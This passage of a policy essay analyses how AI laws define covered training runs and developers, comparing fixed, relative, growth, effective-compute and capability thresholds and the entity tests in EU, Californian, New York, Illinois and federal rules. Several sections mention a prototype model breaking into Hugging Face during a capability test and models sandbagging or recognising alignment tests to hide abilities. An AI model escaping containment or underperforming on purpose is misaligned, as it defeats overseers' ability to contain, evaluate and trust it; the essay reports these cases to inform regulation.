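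days until crossing = (threshold − operations so far) / operations per day

At 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, with chips adding 5 × 10^22 a day, the developer has ten days left.

The end of a training run is much harder to date than the beginning. OpenAI, for example, spent months retraining GPT-4 after August 2022. The European approach sets no end date, because later training by the same provider always adds to the total. This works for counting computing, but a developer could put off any duty that falls due "after training" by continuing to fine-tune. Such a duty needs to be tied to an event that can be identified in the records, such as the end of the large pretraining run or the first time staff use the model for other work.

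## Where to draw the line: fixed, relative and capability thresholds

A law that regulates training runs has to set the point at which a developer's duties begin. Most laws so far use a fixed threshold for training compute, such as 10^25 FLOP, which stays the same until someone amends it. A relative threshold depends on other models, either the largest anyone has trained or the developer's own last one. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. GPT-4 would have been above some of these thresholds and below others.

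### The lines at 10^25 and 10^26

The American threshold is ten times the European one because the two had different purposes. The EU wanted to cover models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day. In 2024 those models had taken roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler in *Training Compute Thresholds*, so a threshold of 10^25 covered them. President Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10^26 to learn about the next generation of models, whose abilities nobody had seen yet. By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model that large.

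GPT-3 fell far short of both thresholds. GPT-4's training compute was about twice the European threshold but only a fifth of the American one. OpenAI could therefore have gone from GPT-3 to GPT-4 under the American rule without filing a report. The European rule would have covered GPT-4 and, on Epoch AI's estimates, no earlier model.

Crossing the compute threshold also has different effects in the US and the EU. Under the executive order's interim rule, 10^26 was the only test for general-purpose models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that in the EU, 10^25 is sufficient but not necessary. A developer above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it after considering the model's size, data, test scores and number of users. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining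 Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because regulators with limited staff need a clear cutoff.

The two thresholds also cover different companies. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $10 million at 2024 prices and a run of 10^26 about $104 million. Those figures include an extra 50% for bugs and hardware trouble. Many companies had spent $10 million on one run, but very few had spent $100 million. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected.

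### Why start with compute

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for a compute threshold. Training with more compute generally produces a more capable model. A developer can easily calculate the total compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. Because large runs are expensive, the rule also doesn't apply to students and small companies.

Compute is also hard to game. A company could train its model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the underlying skill, but it can't simply use less compute and keep the skill, at least not with the same methods.

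Heim and Koessler compare compute thresholds with rules in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and does a fuller study only if it does. The EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Officials use that number to decide which platforms to examine, though reaching it doesn't in itself make a platform dangerous.

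Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led a research group at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is weak and changing, so a threshold could soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well defenders have prepared.

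A chain like this can weaken quickly. Suppose the correlation at each link is 0.8, where 1 would be perfect, and the errors at different links are unrelated. The correlation between compute and risk is then:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

On those invented figures, compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk. That would be enough to choose which models to examine more closely, but it would be a poor basis for banning models.

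Heim and Koessler's answer to Hooker is roughly that regulators should use compute to decide who has to report and run tests, then use the test results to decide which safety measures a developer needs. This works well for a duty to report, but much less well for a permit system, where a developer just over the threshold could be delayed for months while one just under it would face no delay.

Compute is an even weaker guide for specialised models. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the executive order's lower threshold for biological models made sense, because researchers know less about how such models improve with scale. Specialised biological tools also need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models need, so many more people can build them.

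### How many models each line covers

In April 2025 Epoch AI counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025) cite those counts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* and forecast how they will grow. They expect the world's total computing for AI to grow about fourfold a year and assume that 30% to 40% of it will go into training models for release. They then divide that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, when runs within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of the computing.

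The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first three rows count all models released by the end of the year, while the last row counts only that year's new models.

| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
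| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The forecast has held up reasonably well so far. Epoch AI's extrapolation of around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 is higher than Kumar and Manning's median of 24 but within their range. The true counts for 2020 to 2023 also fell within the ranges their method produced, though often near an edge.

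A regulator could have fewer or more models to oversee than the forecast counts. Some of the models will never be on sale in Europe or America, and some older ones will have gone out of use. But the underlying database includes only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. A rule on training would also have to cover models that a company trains but never releases, such as the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face, and the forecast leaves these out.

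Kumar and Manning conclude that governments will need either to hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or to narrow the rule. The problem is clearest with the European threshold, which started as a test for the few most advanced models and could cover 165 by 2028.

### How a fixed line loses its meaning

A fixed line can also cover too little. As methods improve, developers need less computing to reach the same ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. If that pace holds, the computing needed to match a model that took C operations falls after t months to:

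C × 2^(−t/9)

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. By December 2026, 52 months later, a developer could match it with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is not much more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 and far below the European threshold.

Other measurements give a slower decline. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on a set of fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, doubling every 13 months. Matching GPT-4 would then take about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, still well under the European threshold.

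Their largest experiments used only 10^19 FLOP, about one two-millionth of GPT-4's total. This matters because many improvements help large runs much more than small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). A small company may therefore gain less from a new method than a leading developer does, and the danger from training runs below the threshold may grow more slowly than the nine-month figure implies.

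Heim and Koessler give two reasons why a regulator might not lower the threshold as training methods improve. Cheaper training puts more and smaller companies above any given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Society may also learn to cope with a given level of ability, for example by using the same models for defence. So even if a GPT-4-level model now costs very little to train, governments may not need to hear about every one.

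Someone has to make that judgement often. Heim and Koessler suggest reviewing a threshold at least every couple of months. An agency can change a threshold faster than a legislature can, but *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that courts can strike down an agency's definition on grounds that wouldn't apply to a statute. The EU gave the Commission power to amend its threshold, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to using that power.

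### What OpenAI's loss figures add

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the loss of its pretrained models since GPT-3.5 as evidence of how they had improved before any post-training. OpenAI measured all the models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate this loss. Give the model the words "I really like" and look up the probability p that it assigns to the true next word, "chocolate". Do the same for every token in the sample, and then:

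loss = average of −ln(p)

If the model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, the loss would be 0.69. At 60% it would be 0.51.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. By the formula, the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year before that date and by about 17% a year after it.

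Steady growth in compute would not produce this pattern. Under the scaling law OpenAI used for GPT-4, each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Either compute grew much faster, the methods or data improved, or the measurement is misleading.

A fixed compute threshold would have registered OpenAI's progress if it came simply from training much larger models. But better methods could have improved the models this quickly with no increase in compute. Outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations because OpenAI published the losses by date, not by training compute. Raschka would still like to see the same chart against FLOP.

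The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the steep trend is mostly OpenAI catching up. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had. Nobody should therefore expect the trend to continue at the same slope. This seems plausible, but it is still a problem for a fixed threshold, because two years of better methods arrived in a few months.

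The data are also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which can shift the scores. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

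### Gains from reinforcement learning and longer answers

OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven months apart, differ by only about nine points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

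In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the computing used in pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much. They also thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. This now looks like bad advice, because a rule that counted only pretraining would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as much the same model.

The European and Californian compute totals include reinforcement learning, but this addresses only part of the problem. An operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more ability than one used for pretraining, so two models with the same total could differ greatly in what they can do.

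Measures of training don't count the computing a model uses to produce each answer, which also affects what it can do. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began improving faster around the time developers expanded reinforcement learning, used more computing per answer and had models write out their reasoning. These three changes came within a few months of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration. That measure is based on a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, so extra effort may have had less chance to help.

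Caputo warned in January 2025 that laws based on pretraining scale would become less effective as companies turned to reasoning models. That was correct up to late 2025. Caputo also reported growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but OpenAI's 2026 figures show that it started improving again. A law needs to account for progress in both pretraining and reasoning.

### Lines that follow the largest run

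A relative threshold solves the problem of the growing list. In one version that Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator would set the threshold every three months at a tenth of the size of the largest training run so far. Any new model above the threshold would count. As the last row of the table shows, this would cover about 15 new models a year through 2028.

The table slightly exaggerates the contrast with the fixed lines because it compares a running total with a yearly figure. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives roughly 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026 and 48 in 2028, so the yearly count is still far above 15 and keeps rising.

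This rule would have covered GPT-3, the largest model of 2020 in the database Kumar and Manning used, even though it was far below both fixed thresholds. GPT-4 would then have raised the relative threshold to about 2.1 × 10^24. A new model the size of GPT-3 would have been exempt, while one the size of Google's PaLM, at 2.5 × 10^24, would barely have been covered.

Kumar and Manning think regulators might like a steady workload, but they don't claim the rule is better overall. That depends on whether a model's risk comes from the amount of computing used to train it or from its lead over other models. The argument for watching the leading models is that they are the most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before. But a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after another company trains a bigger one.

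The rule would also let one developer change other developers' duties. Suppose the largest run is 10^26 FLOP, so the line is at 10^25. If a company then trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, the line moves to 10^26, and a rival planning a run between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is no longer covered, even though its model hasn't changed. A law could prevent this by also covering every run above a fixed amount of compute, but then the list would start growing again.

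Secrecy is a more practical difficulty, as it was for the pause letter of 2023. The regulator would have to collect the totals in confidence and publish only the resulting threshold. Every developer could still infer from the threshold roughly how large the leader's biggest run had been.

### Growth since the last assessed model

A government that cares about big jumps could define one directly. It could require an assessment whenever a developer's new model takes at least k times as much computing as some earlier model of its own:

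C(new) ≥ k × C(base)

The choice of base makes all the difference, as the GPT series shows. With k set at 10, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 looks like an easy case, since it was about 67-fold. But OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 in between. It did not publish that model's compute, but suppose it was about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The one large step then becomes two steps of about eightfold:

| Base for the comparison | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
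|---|---|---|
| The developer's previous model | 8.3 times, no assessment | 8.1 times, no assessment |
| The last assessed model (GPT-3) | 8.3 times, no assessment | 67 times, assessment |

If a tenfold limit is measured from the most recent model, a developer can scale up indefinitely without an assessment. Three ninefold steps, for example, would produce a 729-fold increase. This could easily happen by accident, because developers can have good engineering reasons to train intermediate models, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. Measuring from the last assessed model prevents this, since any increase beyond tenfold then requires a new assessment, however many models the developer trains in between.

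With GPT-3 as the base, the trigger would have been 3.14 × 10^24 FLOP. According to the reported figures, GPT-4's training run passed that amount on day 15 of 95. OpenAI knew its plans well before then, so it could have given notice before the run started.

The largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold trigger would require an assessment about every 18 months, and a fourfold trigger about once a year. The fourfold trigger would have required an assessment at both steps in the GPT series, even if the base reset.

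A growth rule would miss a new company's first training run, however large, because there is no earlier model to compare it with. It could also easily catch a student whose second toy model uses more than ten times as much computing as the first, even though both are small. Both problems go away if the rule applies only above a fixed minimum and treats a newcomer's first model above that minimum as a jump. The rule would still miss a developer whose models improve without using more computing, which may describe much of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

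### Effective compute

Effective compute is an attempt to include that kind of progress. It multiplies the computing a developer actually used by the improvement in its methods:

effective compute = C × A

Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by A, the number of times more computing the old methods would have needed for the same result. If a developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP and its methods are three times as efficient as those behind its last model, the effective compute is 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, used this measure to set when models had to be tested again. The first version, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

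Effective compute is a sensible tool inside a company, which can run the experiments needed to estimate A. It is much harder to write into law, because the value of A depends on which test defines "the same result" and on whether the tester measures before or after fine-tuning. As Davidson pointed out, A can also vary with scale, since a method may save very little in a small trial and a great deal in a full run. Heim and Koessler recommended against using effective compute in regulation for now, because outsiders could not check it and publishing it might reveal a company's research progress.

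By July 2026, Anthropic's policy had a very different kind of trigger, described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). It applies when progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and the cause is plausibly AI itself, not just more computing. Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thought Anthropic had already met it.

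A trigger based on the rate of progress more closely matches what people fear about AI speeding up its own development. But the definition is too vague for a law with penalties if a company and a well-informed outsider can read much the same evidence and disagree about whether the company has crossed the threshold.

### Capability thresholds

Biden's executive order had a capability definition as well as a compute threshold. The definition covered large, broadly trained models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. The threshold of 10^26 operations was an interim test that companies could apply without arguing about what "serious" means.

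The version of California's SB 1047 that passed the state senate in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, plus any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024. The second clause was meant to keep capable models covered as training got cheaper. The final bill dropped it and added a minimum training cost, which would instead narrow the rule over time.

A capability threshold would have put o3 in a different class from GPT-4o, and it would not require anyone to guess how efficient a developer's methods are. However, nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained. Developers can test partly trained versions during the run, but that is too late to determine who must give notice before it starts.

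A regulator could base a capability threshold on a general index or on tests for particular dangers. A general index is simpler but less precise than a legal threshold needs to be. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro a score of about 155, with a range of 153.0 to 157.2, and GPT-5.3 Codex about 156, with a range of 153.7 to 159.7. A threshold of 156 would separate the two models, even though their ranges overlap too much to show that one is more capable. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of about 147, while Lorica reports 149. If both figures come from the same index, a threshold of 148 would have covered o3 at the higher score but not at the lower one.

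A high general score is also a poor measure of any particular danger. Tests for dangerous abilities are more direct. A tester might ask a model to break into a simulated network or plan the steps of making a pathogen. These tests take far more work, and a failure is hard to interpret because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the right prompt or tools. The Alignment Research Center faced this problem when it tested GPT-4 without being able to fine-tune the model for the task.

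Once a legal duty depends on a score, developers also have a reason to keep the score down. OpenAI's bar exam percentile made GPT-4 look better than it was, but under a capability threshold a company could make its model look worse by choosing weak tests or training the model to do badly on them. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and a model might do it without its developer's knowledge. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which AI agents explored 19 tests of alignment, which examine how a model behaves, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. A model that can recognise the purpose of a test is better able to hide an ability, though the study doesn't prove that any model did so.

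Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on skills useful for AI research and found that those skills were becoming harder to measure as models improved.

Pretraining loss has some appeal as a compromise because it is a single number and reflects better methods as well as more computing. Pachocki proposes it as a shared measure for comparing developers. But it can't be measured until at least part of the model is trained, and scores from companies that divide text differently are hard to compare. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it also leaves out reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss would not have reflected any of the jump from GPT-4o to o3.

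### Compute first, capability second

Heim and Koessler want to use both compute and capability thresholds because the two have nearly opposite faults. Compute is a crude guide to danger, but a developer knows how much a run will use before training starts. Capability tests are a better guide, but they are expensive and come late. It makes sense to attach cheaper duties, such as reporting and testing, to the compute threshold, and to use the test results to decide whether a developer needs costly safeguards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same view and adds that the law should include a way to update the compute threshold.

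Under this arrangement, even good tests can't catch a dangerous model that the compute threshold misses. Suppose developers train 100 large models in a year, and five of them could do serious harm. The threshold selects 30 models for testing, including four of the dangerous ones. Tests that detect 90% of the dangerous models selected would find 3.6 on average. Even perfect tests would find only four, because the fifth would never be tested.

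The first threshold should therefore be fairly low, which is workable only if crossing it places little burden on developers. A law also needs another way to cover dangerous models below the threshold, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model or the similar clause that was removed from SB 1047. A growth trigger measured from a fixed baseline would add a check on large jumps by developers already above the minimum.

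GPT-4 would have been simple to handle under such a system. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI would have had to give notice before the run, based on its planned compute. Testing could have begun in August 2022, when there was a model to test. The red-teamers' results would probably have justified only light duties after that, although a regulator could have insisted on testing a fine-tuned version, which had not been done.

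The prototype that broke into Hugging Face is a harder case, because it did so during a capability test. A rule that required strong containment only after the test results were in would have applied too late. Heim and Koessler allow for this by letting a compute threshold trigger some precautions immediately, which the developer can relax if the model turns out to be safe. For models that can act on their own, those precautions should include secure containment before the tests begin.

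## Which developers a rule would cover

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but the law must also specify who has to carry out the duties. Under a model-based rule, the duties depend on the model. For example, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP has to report on that model. Under an entity-based rule, the duties depend on the company, such as how much it spends on AI research in a year, and can extend to all of its AI work, including its small models and its security.

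The difference matters a lot for a company like OpenAI in 2022, which was training one of the world's most capable models and earning almost nothing.

### The case for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan made a detailed case for entity-based rules in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on developing AI models that can do a wide range of intellectual work. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a law could instead count only spending on computing.

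They argue in part that reasoning models have made training compute a worse guide to ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, yet it beat many leading models at programming. A developer could also run dozens of small models together, and a rule based on each model's compute would not cover the combination.

The rest of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument would hold even if compute were a perfect measure, because some dangers come from the way a company works. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might own two models that are fairly harmless separately, one a skilled agent and the other trained on unpublished data about pathogens, and let the agent use the other model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers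 with banks, which regulators supervise as companies because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

The Hugging Face break-in fits this account well because the prototype's abilities, OpenAI's network setup and its staff's response to an alarm all mattered.

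An entity-based rule also makes it less important to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, because a covered company could report at regular intervals on whatever models it has.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company test to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their spending change more slowly than their models. The list of leading companies does change more slowly, but the difference is smaller for their spending. Fortune reported in January 2023, based on internal documents, that OpenAI expected to spend about $416 million on computing and data in 2022. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research alone in 2024, at least twelve times as much. At the usual growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, the compute used in the largest training runs would have grown 16- to 25-fold over those two years.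 A threshold in dollars would therefore go out of date somewhat more slowly than one in FLOP, but it would still need regular revision.

### How a company could escape

The most serious objection is that a small company could have a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a rule for the biggest spenders might not be enough. They think the rule would still be necessary, because the leading companies would pose risks of their own, but they admit they have no very good answer for other developers. California's legislators reached a similar position in SB 53, where they found that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

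This objection gets stronger as training gets cheaper, because developers that a company test exempts from the paperwork can still have a dangerous model.

A large company could also try to make itself look small. For example, a developer that spends $1.5 billion a year on research could split into two companies that spend $750 million each. American law has several ways of dealing with this. Courts can disregard a company's separate legal existence if its owners use it to evade the law, and banking regulators treat companies under common control as a group. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that evasion would be easy to spot because there are few companies at the frontier. They are probably right about subsidiaries, but independent contractors are harder to deal with because the developer may not control them.

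A spending test also depends on how the law counts the cost of equipment. Suppose a developer buys $3 billion of chips for research and expects them to last four years. If the law counts the full price when the chips are bought, the developer passes a threshold of $1 billion a year in the first year and may fall below it in the next three. If the law spreads the cost evenly, the chips count as $750 million a year and never reach the threshold by themselves. The law needs to specify the method, or companies will choose the one that suits them.

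### The tests in laws and bills

Three American states now use the same two-step test. The test began with California's SB 53, whose text appears in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

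The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have the same test. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in these laws and in similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

These laws combine the two approaches. A company is covered because of a model it develops, but how much it has to do depends on its revenue, and many of its duties concern its general conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

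| Rule | Status | Model test | Company test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Law | Over 10^25 FLOP | None |
| California SB 53 | Law | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue, for heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue, for heavier duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue, for heavier duties |
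| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing costs | None |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Federal bill | Over 10^26 FLOP | None for basic duties; revenue and spending tests for heavier ones |
| California SB 27 | State bill | At least one model over 10^25 FLOP | Over $1 billion of frontier research in 12 months |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Proposal | None | Over $1 billion of AI research in a calendar year |

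SB 1047's $100 million test applied to the cost of training a single model, so a company with no revenue would have had the full set of duties if it spent enough on a training run. When it first passed, New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The amended version replaced this with California's revenue test. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a light-touch approach aimed at the developers of the most powerful and expensive models.

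A revenue test is easy to apply because companies know their revenue for the preceding calendar year soon after it ends, so a developer can usually tell before a training run whether it counts as large. The test also exempts developers that would struggle to pay for audits and compliance staff. However, a developer with little revenue can still build a model that is dangerous before release. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was valued at $32 billion in 2025 without having sold a product. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, California would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one.

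The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from 2026, had a bigger gap of this kind because its company test used revenue alone. A wealthy laboratory with no sales could have trained frontier models without any duties under it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody had formally introduced the draft as of December 2026, and that it would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

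Members of Congress introduced the main oversight provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It has three tiers:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has basic duties from the day it crosses the threshold, whatever its revenue.
- A "large" developer also has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months.
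- A "very large" developer has $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Roughly five companies would qualify.

The bill counts spending regardless of how a company's accountants treat it, which deals with the chip purchase problem. The three-year period makes it harder to escape by moving a purchase from one year to the next. But a laboratory with no revenue would stay in the bottom tier however much it spent. Requiring either high revenue or high spending, instead of both, would fix this.

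California's SB 27, which dates from 7 December 2026 according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, uses spending instead of revenue. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that a company is a "very large frontier developer" if it has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the last 12 months, counting computing and staff pay. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they worry that the test will miss companies it should cover. Only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion, so a developer could stay below the threshold by shifting some of its research to smaller models.

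SB 27 needs a high spending threshold more than SB 53 does, because SB 27 would limit how fast companies develop AI, not just make them publish documents. A modest reporting duty can reasonably apply to many more developers. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites a projection of 239 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, so if lawmakers keep that compute threshold, a company test will become increasingly useful for deciding which developers have the expensive duties.

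### Companies that build on another company's model

Most businesses that use AI are clearly outside the state laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot has no duties under that law, even if its revenue is far above $500 million.

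Fine-tuning falls between using a model and making one. California's law is unclear about it because it refers to the computing that the developer itself has used, and New York copied that wording. Illinois's law covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications count the original run. A prosecutor there would therefore have a slightly better argument that a company can become a frontier developer by fine-tuning someone else's model. It would be odd if a small adjustment had that effect, so a court might well reject the argument. The EU's one-third rule does give companies a numerical threshold.

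Exempting most fine-tuners makes sense when the original developer is covered, because that developer knows the model best and can do the expensive tests once. The exemption works badly when the original developer is abroad and ignores the law, or when the fine-tuner deliberately adds a dangerous skill. In both cases, the company that changed the model may be the only one a state can enforce the law against. In the second case, a duty based on what the modification does would work better than one based on revenue or compute.

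Distillation creates a similar gap. The first version of the RAISE Act covered some distilled models, but the final version does not, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

### Publishers of open weights

None of the three state laws exempts developers who publish their weights. All three define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and publishing the weights makes it available for all of these. A company that trained an open-weight model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, but someone who only hosts a copy for others to download is not.

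European law exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, but removes most of that exemption if the model is in the systemic-risk class.

It makes sense for a rule to cover the original publisher, who can test the model before giving up control of it. A rule that selects developers by company can't address copies that other people modify afterwards, so it has to rely mostly on the publisher's duties before release.

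### Universities and governments

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing for researchers in the state. California has no such exemption, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out.

Few universities could afford a training run above 10^26 FLOP, which costs tens of millions of dollars before staff pay. But the revenue test counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. Northwestern University in Illinois takes in far more than $500 million a year from sources such as tuition and grants, so if it trained a model with that much compute, it would be a large frontier developer with the same duties as OpenAI. A start-up with billions from investors but no sales would have fewer duties. A law could avoid this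 by counting only AI revenue, or by testing AI spending instead of revenue.

The New York and Illinois laws apply to a "person", which both define to include individuals, companies and any other "nongovernmental organization". This definition leaves out government agencies. In Illinois it probably also leaves out the state's public universities, but not private ones such as Northwestern. California's law does not define the word.

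American nuclear weapons laboratories are a harder case, because private contractors run them for the federal government. A contractor is nongovernmental, so the state laws as worded could cover it, but the Constitution limits how far a state can regulate federal work. The state laws also exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. A company that trains a frontier model for the military is still a frontier developer, but it would not have to count the danger from the military's lawful use of the model as a catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act similarly excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

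These gaps may be unavoidable in a state law, and an army is unlikely to publish safety reports about its own weapons. But a government laboratory can lose control of a model just as a company can. A national law could require these laboratories to report in secret to an independent office, as some countries already do for military nuclear safety.

### Foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's law has no such limit, which may make it more vulnerable in court, because American judges sometimes strike down state laws that interfere too much with business in other states. MultiState suggests that New York's limit could help protect its law from such a challenge.

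New York's wording covers a Chinese developer whose open-weight model runs on a computer in Manhattan, but the state would struggle to check the developer's training compute or collect a fine if the developer had no office or customers in America. A government has far more influence over a foreign company that wants to sell access to its model, because it can threaten to bar the company from the market.

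If a foreign company trains a model abroad and keeps it for its own use, only that company's own government could oversee the training. This is one reason some supporters of regulation want international agreements.

### Cloud providers and outside researchers

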